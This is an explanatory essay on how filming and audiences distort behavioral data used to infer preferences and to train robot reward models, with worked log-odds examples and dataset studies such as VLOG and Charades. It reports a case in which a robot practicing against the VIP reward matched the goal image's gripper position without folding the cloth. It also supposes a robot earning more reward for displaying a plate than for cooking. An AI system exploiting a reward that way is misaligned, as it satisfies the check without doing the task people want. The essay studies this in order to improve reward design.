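# Behavior performed for an audience as evidence of what people want

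## How an audience comes between recorded behavior and what a person wants

People's recorded behavior is a common source of evidence about their goals. A woman makes her bed on camera, and a viewer, or a computer program that learns from video, concludes that she likes a made bed. That conclusion is fair if she would have made the bed anyway. But if she was filming a morning routine video to post online, she had a second reason to make the bed, because other people would see it. Without the camera, she might have left it unmade.

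YouTube (2026) counted more than 450,000 uploads with "morning routine" in the title in the first half of 2026. A program that learned about mornings from such videos would be trained on many examples of made beds, and it would need some way to tell how many of the beds were made for the viewers.

The woman's private objective is what she would pursue in a situation if no audience affected the choice. The audience payoff is what she gains or avoids because others see the behavior, such as views, pay, approval or blame. People want approval too, but separating it from the private objective is useful in practice. A household robot that learned from the filmed morning without accounting for the audience would make her bed every day, even when neither she nor anyone else cared.

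The idea is much older than online video. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared ordinary social life to theater. People manage the impression they make while "front stage" and stop performing "backstage". On that view, even an unfilmed morning is fully private only if no partner or flatmate is around to see the bed.

### Staging, selection and reactivity

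An audience can distort the record in three ways. One is staging, which means arranging or inventing the recorded event. For example, a woman who has already made her bed rumples it and makes it again for the camera. Still pictures can be staged too. The computer vision paper *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) describes the results of an internet search for "bedroom" as "hopelessly staged", with the beds almost always made.

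Selection is the filtering that determines which behavior people film, keep, upload, find and put in a dataset. It matters even if nobody acts any differently. The woman might film seven mornings and post only the tidiest, or post all seven and have no researcher ever find them. Fouhey and colleagues point out that people have little reason to tag a video with something as dull as opening a fridge, so a search for it turns up few good examples, while a search for the high jump works well.

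Reactivity, often called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in real behavior caused by knowing that one is observed. In the bed-making example, she really does make the bed, but she wouldn't have done so without an audience. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports such an effect in an experiment with about 700 people, who could take money for themselves or direct a €350 donation to tuberculosis treatment in India, enough on average to save one life. When offered a fixed €100, 59% gave it up for the donation if nobody could trace the choice to them, and 63% did if they knew that other people would observe and judge them. Other participants had to state their choice at each of a list of prices, and the share of them giving up €100 was 48% when untraced and 72% when observed. A similar audience therefore raised the share by 4 or 24 percentage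 points, depending on how the experimenters posed the choice. The statistical support for that difference is marginal, and Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Other researchers have measured reactivity in everyday settings, including hospital hand washing.

### How a program gets from behavior to goals

A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how well they serve a goal. Some reward functions are easy to write. In chess, a win can score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a program can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A rule for a properly cleaned table is much harder to write. Researchers therefore often work backwards from a demonstration, a recorded sequence of behavior from which a model learns. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior by assuming that the behavior serves it. Andrew Ng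 and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Economists had been doing something very similar for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the economists' work back to Daniel McFadden's models of consumer choice in the 1970s, and show that the two fields now use nearly the same mathematics. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Route choice is a favorable case for this method because few people choose their road to work to impress viewers.

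The original version of the method treats observed behavior as optimal, which is too strict for people who oversleep and forget things. Most later work uses a noisy-choice rule instead. In the form given by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability that a person picks an option rises with the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

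The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two reasons for using an exponential. First, suppose a person always takes the option that looks best but perceives each option's value with some random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula above follows exactly. Second, the rule satisfies the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. Neither reason proves that people choose this way, but the rule is a workable approximation and a very convenient one, as the case of two options shows.

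Let the options be to make the bed or to leave it, and set β to 1, which only fixes the units of value. The two probabilities are then:

P(make) = exp(V(make)) / [exp(V(make)) + exp(V(leave))]

P(leave) = exp(V(leave)) / [exp(V(make)) + exp(V(leave))]

Divide the top line by the bottom one and the denominators cancel, leaving exp(V(make) − V(leave)). Taking the natural logarithm gives:

ln[P(make) / P(leave)] = V(make) − V(leave)

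The left-hand side is the log-odds of making the bed, which an observer can estimate by counting the mornings when the person does and doesn't make it. It equals the difference in value between making the bed and leaving it unmade, so zero means the person is indifferent.

Suppose the woman makes her bed on 90% of filmed mornings and 50% of unfilmed ones. The log-odds of her making it are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, on filmed mornings and ln(0.5/0.5), or 0, on unfilmed ones. The first figure suggests that she clearly prefers a made bed, but the second suggests no preference.

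### Adding the audience

The rule as it stands has no place for anyone watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the classic method treats the human as acting optimally "in isolation". The simplest repair is a second term:

total value = private value + w × audience payoff

The weight w measures how much the audience affects the choice. Bénabou and colleagues use a similar weight in their own model, covering both how visible an action is and how much the person cares about looking good. When that weight is zero, choices in their model reveal true preferences.

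Put the sum into the two-option formula and the log-odds become:

log-odds of making the bed = difference in private value + w × difference in audience payoff

On unfilmed mornings w is 0 and the bed is made half the time, so the difference in private value must be 0. If private value is the same on filmed mornings, the whole 2.2 comes from the audience. An observer who sees only the filmed mornings and assumes that w = 0 will attribute the whole 2.2 to private value, and will predict a made bed on 90% of unfilmed mornings instead of 50%.

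More footage only makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. The standard error on the 2.2 is about 0.33 with 100 filmed mornings and about 0.03 with 10,000.

The formula depends on the difference in audience payoff between the options. Viewers who like a neat bed probably don't mind whether she starts with the pillows or the sheet, so their presence adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. On that question, the footage is as good as a hidden camera's. The term can also be negative. Some morning routine videos are parodies, and someone who gets laughs for a chaotic bedroom may well keep a tidier one off camera. The careless observer then underrates how much that person likes order. An audience that is there to learn can even improve the evidence. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people who are deliberately demonstrating a task tend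 to act in ways that make the goal easier to read.

Psychology has a worked-out precedent for the extra term. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how observers judge contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it; if one steals, the thief takes everything; if both steal, nobody gets anything. A player who cared only for money would always steal, yet about half of the real contestants split. The paper first models an anonymous game, in which players value money and dislike unequal outcomes. It then models the public game by adding a weighted value for reputation, meaning what onlookers will conclude about the player's motives. Both models use the exponential choice rule. Running the public model backwards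 from a player's choice gives estimates of the private and reputational motives together.

The model's estimates came close to those of human observers, who took a decision to split as a sign that the player cared less about money and more about not seeming greedy. People watching a game show apparently make some allowance for the cameras without being told to. We can't tell from this comparison whether they allow the right amount, because Houlihan and colleagues compared the model with observers' opinions and did not try to establish what the contestants wanted.

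The audience term describes reactivity, but selection can produce the same log-odds without any change in behavior. Suppose the woman makes her bed on half of her filmed mornings, as she does off camera, but uploads 90% of the clips with a made bed and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 filmed mornings, she uploads 45 clips with a made bed and 5 without, so the made bed appears in 90% of the uploads and the log-odds are again 2.2. In general, selection adds the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two upload rates, here ln 9, to the log-odds of the behavior.

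Staging is a worse problem for the inference because it changes the options a person is choosing between. Jeon and colleagues point out that the observer of a demonstration never sees the alternatives and has to guess them, and that a wrong guess can spoil the result. A woman who rumples a made bed to remake it is choosing between this scene and another. Leaving the bed unmade and getting on with her day wasn't an option, so the log-odds of her making the bed are very weak evidence of how she values making it.

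### The limit on what footage can reveal

Footage with a constant audience therefore reveals only the sum of the private value difference and the audience's effect. A log-odds of 2.2 could come from a private difference of 2.2 and an indifferent audience, a private difference of 0 and an audience effect of 2.2, or 1.1 from each. It could also come from a private difference of 3 and an audience that prefers mess, which lowers the total by 0.8. All of these predict the same 90%, so no algorithm can choose among them from the filmed mornings alone.

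This is one case of a well-known problem. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior, no method that uses the behavior alone can tell them apart, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out formally. An observer also can't just pick the simplest explanation, here that she likes made beds. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a bias toward simplicity is not enough, in general, to recover a person's true preferences. When a model leaves out something that influenced the choice, the learned reward can include that influence as if it were a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists beliefs, constraints and selection among the influences that can be mistaken for preferences in this way. The influence of an audience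 can be too.

An observer can separate what a person wants from what they do for an audience by watching them in front of different audiences. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves a related result for simulated agents whose reward is their own private reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others in their group. Watching one group leaves the private rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows the weights, but watching the same agents in several sufficiently different groups removes nearly all of the ambiguity. The parallel is loose, since those agents care about the others' welfare and a vlogger cares about the viewers' reaction, but varying the audience follows the same logic. The stakes are similar too. When Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to generate altruistic behavior from estimates that still mixed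 private rewards with altruism, the result could be actively hostile.

For the bed, comparing filmed and unfilmed mornings works only if nothing else differs between them, which is doubtful. If she films on Sundays, after a long sleep, part of the 2.2 is due to the day rather than the camera. The camera may also make her more careful in general, which would raise β and magnify any preference she already had. That can't explain the invented figures, because her log-odds on unfilmed mornings are zero, and a higher β leaves them at zero. But if she had made the bed on 70% of unfilmed mornings, for log-odds of about 0.85, extra care alone could have raised that to 90% with no change in what she valued.

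An observer working from video also cannot see what a person does on unfilmed mornings. The observer can instead use a prior, a starting estimate of how strongly people tend to hold each motive. Houlihan and colleagues use one to infer both private and reputational motives from a single decision. If other evidence suggests that most people do not care whether their beds are tidy when they are alone, the observer can reasonably attribute a tidy bed on video mostly to the presence of viewers. But the observer is then relying on that other evidence to separate the two motives, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than that evidence.

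## Robot reward models that read progress from human video

Engineers who train robots on video mostly choose the task themselves, usually with a written instruction such as "open the microwave", rather than infer what the person on screen wants. They use the video to learn what progress toward that result looks like. To do this they use a reward model, which here means a trained network that scores behavior from video. Many reward models give a progress estimate, which is how close the task seems to completion at a given frame.

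A robot that learns by trial and error needs estimates of its progress because success is rare at first. An arm may fail thousands of times before it opens a door, and until then a reward for open doors gives it nothing to learn from. A score that rises when the gripper reaches the handle is useful much earlier. Experts can write such scores by hand, but they need a new one for every task, while videos of people opening doors already exist.

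*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists several ways to turn such videos into a score. DVD learns to classify whether two videos show the same task, so a robot's attempt scores well if it matches a person's. XIRL measures how far the robot's current view is from a view of the goal. A simpler approach estimates progress from elapsed time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) that methods of this type often assume later frames of a successful recording are closer to completion than earlier ones.

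### From pairs of frames to a reward

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, offer a clean example of the clock method. They start with a video of a successful attempt, T frames long, and pick any two frames, u and v. The label for the pair is the time between them as a share of the whole video:

distance(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a 101-frame video of a drawer opening, the pair of frames 21 and 71 gets the label 0.5, meaning half the task lies between them. In reverse order, the pair gets −0.5. Every label comes from the frame numbers, so nobody has to annotate the video.

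A network then learns to predict the label from the two pictures alone. The backward pairs show it what lost progress looks like, even though the videos contain only successes. Training favors frames that are close together, with the chance of drawing a given gap proportional to 1/gap, because the robot will need judgments about very small steps. The network spreads its prediction over 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of predicting a single number. Without the bins, it blurred short, decisive moments such as lifting a ball.

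Once trained, the network stays fixed while the robot practices. After each step it compares the last camera picture with the new one, and the predicted distance becomes the reward for that step:

reward = predicted distance(previous frame, new frame) + α × success

Success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much it counts.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with 100 demonstrations per task. TimeRewarder reached the highest success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten, within 200,000 steps of practice per task. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine. In one failed attempt, the arm moved as if opening a window but never touched the handle. Two older methods counted this as progress because it looked like the real action, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when an arm engaged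 with the window.

Those demonstrations came from scripted programs, so they provide little evidence about human video. The researchers also built real-world copies of three of the tasks and filmed people doing them, with 20 videos per task from a fixed camera and 20 from varying viewpoints. Training on either 20 human videos or one simulated demonstration gave low success rates. Combining them gave much higher rates, so the human videos helped even though the researchers had staged them for this purpose. When 100 simulated demonstrations were available, adding the human videos sped up learning slightly but otherwise made little difference.

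When Liu and colleagues removed the success term from the reward formula, the robot completed parts of the tasks but never a whole one within the 200,000 steps. The videos helped the robot make progress, but it still depended on a separate signal for when it had finished.

The justification for using time makes the strong assumption that the demonstrator always takes the shortest route to the goal. If each step also has a reward of −1, the value of any moment is minus the number of steps left, so elapsed time measures value exactly. Early inverse reinforcement learning made the same optimality assumption, which fails when, for example, a person stops to answer the phone.

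Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with back-and-forth motion. In their example, a hand reaches toward a drawer, puts something in and withdraws, so the same image appears four steps and one step from the end. A network that sees single frames can't tell the two moments apart and predicts roughly the average, 2.5. They suggest giving the network several recent frames instead. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that takes a short visual history and also learns to predict whether progress is rising, flat or falling.

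### What editing does to the score

Online video adds problems that a laboratory recording doesn't have, as a hypothetical cooking video of 100 frames, five seconds apart, illustrates. Frames 1 to 5 are a teaser showing the finished dish on the counter, and the cooking starts with raw onions at frame 6. A jump cut between frames 40 and 41 skips 20 minutes of simmering. The finished meal is on the counter at frame 90, and for the last ten frames the cook holds the plate up to the camera and smiles.

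A time-based score measured from the first frame is (t − 1)/99. The table's last column gives the share of real cooking time that has passed, with the simmering added back.

| Frame | What it shows | Time-based score | Cooking done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Teaser of the finished dish | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Raw onions | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 40 | Thin sauce, before the cut | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 41 | Thick sauce, after the cut | 0.40 | 0.85 |
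| 90 | Finished meal on the counter | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 | Cook holding up the plate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The teaser frames' scores are off by almost the whole scale. TimeRewarder's rule would label the change from the finished dish at frame 3 to raw onions at frame 6 as progress of 0.03, and the reverse change as a small step backward. The jump cut makes twenty minutes of simmering count as only 0.01 of progress, while the chopping and frying before the cut count as 0.34, about three times their share of the cooking time. Only the last frame has the right score, and the rule would give it a 1 whatever it showed.

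The posed ending scores 0.10 above the finished meal, though the food hasn't changed. In practice the gap could be much larger, because the teaser and frame 90 show the same plate on the same counter. Measured from the raw onions, the teaser's label is −0.03 and frame 90's is 0.85. A network that can't distinguish the two will tend toward their average, 0.41. The raised plate and the smile appear only at the end, so this averaging doesn't lower frame 100's score of 0.95. A robot practicing against these scores could get more reward for showing off the plate than for finishing the meal.

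That result depends on what the teaser shows. If it showed the smiling cook, the posed shot would score lower and the plate on the counter would keep its score. A few odd videos in a large collection would do little damage, but teasers and posed endings are conventions of cooking videos, so collecting more videos would add more of the same errors.

### Rewarding the motion of objects

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, object to measuring progress by time remaining because people hesitate and leave one job to do another. Under that measure, an interruption lowers the value of every frame before it, including frames where the person was working well.

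Their alternative is based on how objects move. For a task such as opening a microwave, they retrieve clips with a matching label from Ego4D and Epic-Kitchens, two large collections of egocentric video, filmed with cameras worn by the people doing the tasks. Searching for clips by task has its own biases. Software tracks points on the microwave through each clip, and a network learns to predict where each point will go next. When the robot tries the task, the reward at each step depends on how well the points move in the predicted directions. A point adds 1 if it moves exactly as predicted and nothing if it moves at a right angle or the opposite way. With this method, an interruption spoils only the rewards for the steps during which it happens.

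Verghese and Atkeson compared the motion method with VIP, an older method based on time to the goal. In simulation, the two did about equally well at opening a cabinet, and the motion method was clearly better at opening a microwave. In the real-world tests, a robot arm started with a policy learned from ten remote-controlled demonstrations and practiced for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The success rates below are averages over three training runs, with 20 test attempts each.

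| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practicing with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one failed attempt, the arm missed the microwave handle and pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave it some reward for the movement. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to where a successful fold ends, and stop there. The goal picture showed a gripper above a folded cloth, and the robot matched the gripper's position without folding the cloth. The posed ending in the cooking video could lead to the same mistake.

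The comparison used only three runs, and VIP's results varied a lot between them. Verghese and Atkeson also point out that VIP is a general model that takes a picture of the goal, while they trained a separate model for each task. TimeRewarder also beat VIP in simulation, but neither paper compares the two newer methods with each other.

Verghese and Atkeson call their result a model of human preferences, which they explain as "how objects tend to move at each step in the task". "Typical execution" would be a more accurate name, because a preference normally involves an alternative, as when someone would rather have a made bed than an unmade one. Every clip here is labeled with the task, so the data contain no examples of people choosing to leave the microwave shut. The network can learn from these clips that microwave doors swing outward, but not how much anyone wanted the door open.

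If most clips of a dish ended with the cook raising the plate to the camera, the network would learn to predict a rising plate, and the robot would earn reward for raising one. The network also receives the current time as a fraction of the clip, so a teaser would distort its timing. Following objects avoids crediting a robot for motion that achieves nothing, but it doesn't remove actions that people perform for viewers, because those actions move objects too.

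### General reward models and their training data

A general reward model takes any instruction and any video and scores how well they match. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The 45,072 training examples come from recordings of robots and include no human video.

Most of those recordings are successful demonstrations, which is a form of selection, and a model that has seen few failures has trouble recognizing one. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from the successes, without filming anything new. They kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot and changed the instruction to "clean the pot", which the video doesn't satisfy. They also cut successful videos short. On a test set of 2,831 examples that people had checked, the smaller model's grades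 were off by an average of 0.845 when its training included these created failures and 1.450 when it didn't, even though the training data still included real failures from one type of robot.

The larger model had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models compared. Lee and colleagues also used it to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with human rewards.

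*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Robometer, a reward model that scores every frame of a video. For successful demonstrations, the target score is again the fraction of the video that has elapsed, t/T. The model also learns from pairs of videos by predicting which one better fulfills the instruction. A success ranks above a failure, a video of the right task above a video of the wrong one, and a video played forward above one that partly rewinds. The paper calls this preference prediction, but the preferred video is the one that gets closer to the instructed result.

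The pairs were essential because a model can track elapsed time almost perfectly and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad. With progress labels alone, Robometer's scores on successful videos from unfamiliar settings had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time. But when it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, its agreement with the true order was only 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding comparisons raised that agreement to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time hardly changed.

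Human video is a small part of Robometer's training set. Of the 1,059,370 recordings, 37,030 (3.5%) are human-only clips from Epic-Kitchens, and another 35,902 (3.4%) belong to sets that pair people with robots. Even if every recording in the paired sets showed a person, the human share would be under 7%. The researchers used the Epic-Kitchens clips only for comparisons, and took no progress labels from them, because the clips' descriptions and end times were too unreliable.

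The researchers also found a partial remedy for misleading endings. People who operate robots often let the recording run on after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten recordings from each source, estimated where the work usually ends, and gave every later frame a score of 1. In the cooking video, a cutoff at frame 90 would give the posed shot the same score as the finished meal instead of a higher one. The teaser would still get the wrong score, and a single cutoff for a whole source would work poorly for vloggers if their endings vary in length.

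*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and harder test of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including attempts where the robot wipes a table and the stain stays, or knocks over a shelf it has just filled. Both general models were good at picking out finished work. The tenth of attempts that each model ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. The models were much worse at detecting lost progress. Robometer detected 26% of the moments when the state of the task got worse, and the smaller RoboReward model detected 4%. But Robometer detected more than half of the cases where a robot had achieved something and then undone it.

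No evaluator handled lost progress reliably, and when elapsed time didn't match the real state of the task, most evaluators' scores followed elapsed time. *Yuheng* (2026) likewise attributes overoptimistic scores on stalled attempts to training on t/T, elapsed time as a fraction of total time. *EgoTSR++* (2026) states that temporal order "does not define task progress on its own".

### How a task advances and why anyone does it

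Much of what these models learn should still be accurate when the people in the videos are performing. A woman who rumples her bed and makes it again for the camera still pulls the sheet up before she puts the pillows on, so her video is good evidence of how to make a bed. Likewise, a video of someone who cooks a meal only because viewers expect it is still good evidence of how to cook that meal.

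Whoever writes the instruction supplies these models' goal, so the models don't need to infer whether the person in the video wants the bed made. Given the instruction "make the bed", a reward model would score the same footage identically whether that person loves a tidy room or makes the bed only when filmed. The audience's influence becomes a problem again if a developer uses the same videos to decide which instructions a household robot should follow, for example by counting how often people make their beds on film.

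The separation isn't perfect, because a reward model also learns what counts as finished. Suppose beds in online videos usually end up with six cushions on them, while most people at home stop at the duvet. A model trained on the videos with time labels would score the duvet stage at perhaps 0.8, and a robot would keep going until the cushions were in place. Adding cushions is partly a matter of taste, and the taste here may be the viewers'. A grade tied to a written instruction, as in RoboReward, offers some protection if the instruction is specific, but "make the bed" leaves open whether to add cushions.

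Nobody seems to have published a test of these models on staged and unstaged footage of the same tasks, so how much staging matters in practice is unknown. Liang, Lin and colleagues compare their benchmark with 12 others on five properties, such as whether the failures are natural, but staging isn't one of them. The videos in their own benchmark all show robots.

The closest comparison comes from a remark about Robometer's early development. Training only on Epic-Kitchens, where people cook in their own kitchens, helped the model score robot videos, but training only on EgoDex, where people carry out set tabletop tasks, did not. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suspect that the variety and clutter of the kitchens made the difference, though the more natural behavior could also explain it. A proper test would keep the rooms and tasks the same and change only whether people were performing.

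## Two attempts to collect ordinary home life: Charades and VLOG

Footage from real, cluttered kitchens, like the clips in Epic-Kitchens, is a fairly recent resource. In the mid-2010s, a research team had trouble finding videos of people opening a fridge or getting dressed. When Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016, *Hollywood in Homes*) searched YouTube for everyday actions such as drinking from a cup, they got entertaining and often atypical videos. Their explanation was that "boring videos have no viewership", so nobody has a reason to upload them.

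Search results can't establish that much, because a results page lists videos that match the search terms and that the site ranks highly. Dull footage could sit on the site for years without appearing there. But searching for an action does produce a strange sample. *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (Ignat, Burdick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "drinking tea", which mainly brings up oddities such as dogs or birds drinking it.

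### Acting out scripts at home

Sigurdsson and colleagues commissioned the boring videos themselves. They named their dataset Charades, after the party game in which one player acts out a phrase and the others guess it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, acted in the videos.

The researchers first went through the scripts of 549 films to see which nouns and verbs came up in each of 15 kinds of room, and picked 40 objects and 30 actions to use as prompts. A worker then saw one room, five random objects and five random actions, and used two of the objects and two of the actions to write a short paragraph about realistic, commonplace activity at home. Workers filmed themselves acting out these paragraphs in their own homes, for about 30 seconds each. Other workers watched each video and had to pick the matching script from several. This produced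 9,848 videos of 267 people on three continents.

The vocabulary came from films, which is a little odd, since the researchers had rejected film footage as too exciting. This probably did little harm, because they chose generic words and left the story to the writers.

Getting people to act was harder. In a pilot, no worker took the job until the pay reached $3 a video. The researchers later lowered the base pay to $1 by adding bonuses, including $5 for a worker's first video and another payment at every fifteenth.

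Charades therefore replaced a performance for viewers with a performance for an employer. The actors gained nothing from views, but they were still acting for a reward from other people. A man who opens his fridge in a Charades video is following a script and need not be hungry. The advantage is that researchers paying for recognizable, ordinary actions don't reward a spotless kitchen or a good joke, as an online audience might.

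That trade-off is a good one for learning what opening a fridge looks like in a lived-in home. But Charades may be worse than a vlog for learning why people open fridges, since a vlogger at least chose to make breakfast. The line-up check also gave actors a reason to make their actions easy to interpret, but the goal a viewer could infer from those actions came from a scriptwriter.

The random seeds also make the dataset useless for measuring how often people do things. People do a few things constantly and many things rarely, but Sigurdsson and colleagues note that words in Charades are spread fairly evenly. The number of videos with a towel in them depends mostly on the seeds. The researchers have more faith in the order of actions, which they take to reflect human behavior. In their data, people tend to stand up before opening a window and look out of it afterwards. But these patterns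 come from writers imagining a dull scene, so they are evidence of what people think others do at home. The writers are surely right about windows, but they may be less reliable about how often someone stops washing up partway through.

*Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2018) made a related complaint about scripted recordings. People who follow instructions go through the steps in order, but in ordinary life at home they look for things, change their minds and wash a few dishes while the food cooks. Scripts remove this behavior, including the switching between jobs that is one of the few visible signs of how a person ranks them.

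### Searching for an action or mining it from other footage

Fouhey and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with a dataset called VLOG. They distinguish explicit gathering, where researchers choose an action and search for videos of it, from implicit gathering, where researchers collect footage that people posted for some other reason and look for actions inside it. Plenty of boring actions were on YouTube, inside videos that had something else to attract viewers. Few people would upload a video of opening a fridge, but a video called "A day in the life of a stay at home mom" may well show someone opening one.

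To find videos for VLOG, the researchers ran 823 queries, such as "daily routine 2013" and "tidying bedroom", in English and 13 other European languages, and kept up to 1,000 results from each. Only 23% of these candidates were suitable, meaning that they showed people handling things indoors and were filmed by a camera that wasn't worn on the head. The rest included gymnastics routines, product videos and people talking about their routines. The candidates totaled about 14 terabytes, too much to download easily, so the researchers labeled 1,500 videos by hand and trained a classifier to judge the others from four thumbnail images each.

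| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search YouTube with 823 queries | 216,000 videos |
| Classify videos by their thumbnails | 20,000 videos |
| Cut into shots, keep those with a still camera that last at least 2 seconds | 572,000 clips |
| Classify the clips | 139,000 clips |
| Have workers remove adult content and clips where no hand touches anything | 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders |

These filters removed much of the most obvious performance, including slow pans across well-kept houses, monologues, and pleas to subscribe. The remaining clips average about ten seconds and show hands touching objects. The people who made them were still filming for viewers, often with a tripod and good lighting, and some earned advertising money.

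Mining vlogs produced far more examples than searching for particular objects. VLOG has 296 clips of people touching a microwave, though nobody searched for microwaves, while Charades has two. Across 15 kinds of object, VLOG averaged five times as many examples as the largest earlier dataset. Its biggest relative lead was in beds, because many of the source videos start in the morning. VLOG's frequencies therefore reflect what vloggers like to film, so it is no better than Charades for counting how often people do things.

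### Testing models trained on searched-for pictures

Fouhey and colleagues then used VLOG to test two existing models trained on pictures that researchers had gathered by searching for each category. One was a scene classifier trained on Places365, a set of 1.8 million images covering 365 kinds of place. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right answer is among the model's five best guesses, was 85% on Places365's own images and 43% on frames from VLOG. People could agree on the room in every one of these VLOG frames, but the model often mistook kitchens for laboratories or ice cream parlors and would have needed 28 guesses to reach 80%.

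The researchers explained that the kitchens in Places365 have clear counters, the bedrooms have made beds, and the photographers stood well back to show off the room. A model trained on such pictures is poorly prepared for a stovetop in use or a close view of a dresser.

Tidiness and camera distance are separate problems, since a dresser filmed at arm's length is hard to place whether or not the bed behind it is made. The researchers' figures help separate the two. Accuracy was 66.5% when the nearest object was between 1.2 and 3.7 meters from the camera, 48.2% between 0.45 and 1.2 meters, and 28.2% any closer. Of the 42 points lost overall, 18.5 are missing even in the most distant of these three groups, and the other 23.5 are associated with closer views. More than half of the drop is therefore associated with camera distance, which has nothing to do with how anyone behaves.

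Tidiness doesn't account for all of the remaining 18.5 points either. Some photographs in Places365 may have been taken from more than 3.7 meters away, and the 85% is an average over all 365 kinds of place, while the VLOG frames show only rooms in homes. To isolate the effect of made beds and clear counters, someone would have to photograph the same rooms from the same spot before and after tidying.

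The second model was an object detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Fouhey and colleagues looked only at detections with a confidence above 0.9. Among these, 96% of the "refrigerator" detections were correct on COCO, compared with 44% on VLOG. The false detections on VLOG included shelf-like patterns, such as an empty bookshelf that someone was cleaning.

The proposed cause is missing negatives, meaning pictures of things that resemble the target but aren't it. In the researchers' clearest example, the people who built COCO looked for giraffes rather than documenting the savannah, so it has no leopards, and a model can identify a giraffe by blotchy texture alone. In the same way, shelves were enough to identify a refrigerator. If that hypothesis is right, the fall from 96% to 44% comes from selection without any staging. Few people photograph an empty bookshelf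 and tag it, so the remedy would be a broader set of pictures.

Both tests compare pictures found by searching with vlogs, which are also public. The vlogs represent realistic homes, but vloggers may tidy up before filming too. If they do, the gap between the searched pictures and unfilmed homes could be larger than these results suggest.

### Why pouring coffee is more reliable than the morning around it

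Fouhey and colleagues acknowledge that the routines in lifestyle vlogs are "aspirational as opposed to accurate", but argue that the interactions are still realistic. Waking at seven to a cup of black coffee may be an ideal, but the vlogger still pours the coffee the way people normally do. They give this as a reason to trust their data but don't test it. The distinction between routines and interactions is useful, and it becomes more precise with four levels of goal instead of two.

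| Level | In the coffee video | What a household robot might take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Tilting the pot | How to pour without spilling |
| Immediate goal | Coffee in the cup | When to stop pouring |
| Daily plan | Coffee at seven, then exercise | When to have coffee ready |
| Life priority | A disciplined, healthy life | Whether to wake her or let her sleep |

An audience has little effect on how a vlogger pours coffee, because viewers have little reason to reward a particular tilt of the pot and gravity allows few ways of pouring. She may turn the cup toward the lens or pour more slowly than usual, but a robot that copied her would still get coffee into a cup. We can infer her immediate goal of filling the cup almost as safely, because there is coffee in it at the end, but it is less safe to infer that she drinks it.

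Viewers have strong preferences about a vlogger's daily plan, and the plan is easy to fake. She can film the seven o'clock scene at noon, or film it once and present it as her daily routine. The Swaddle's *The Fantasy of Elevated Daily Lives Is What Keeps Us Hooked* describes influencers who add meditation, exercise and several kinds of journaling to their filmed mornings, partly because each extra step is another chance to feature a sponsor. A program that treated these videos as accurate records would infer that people want to fill their mornings with such activities.

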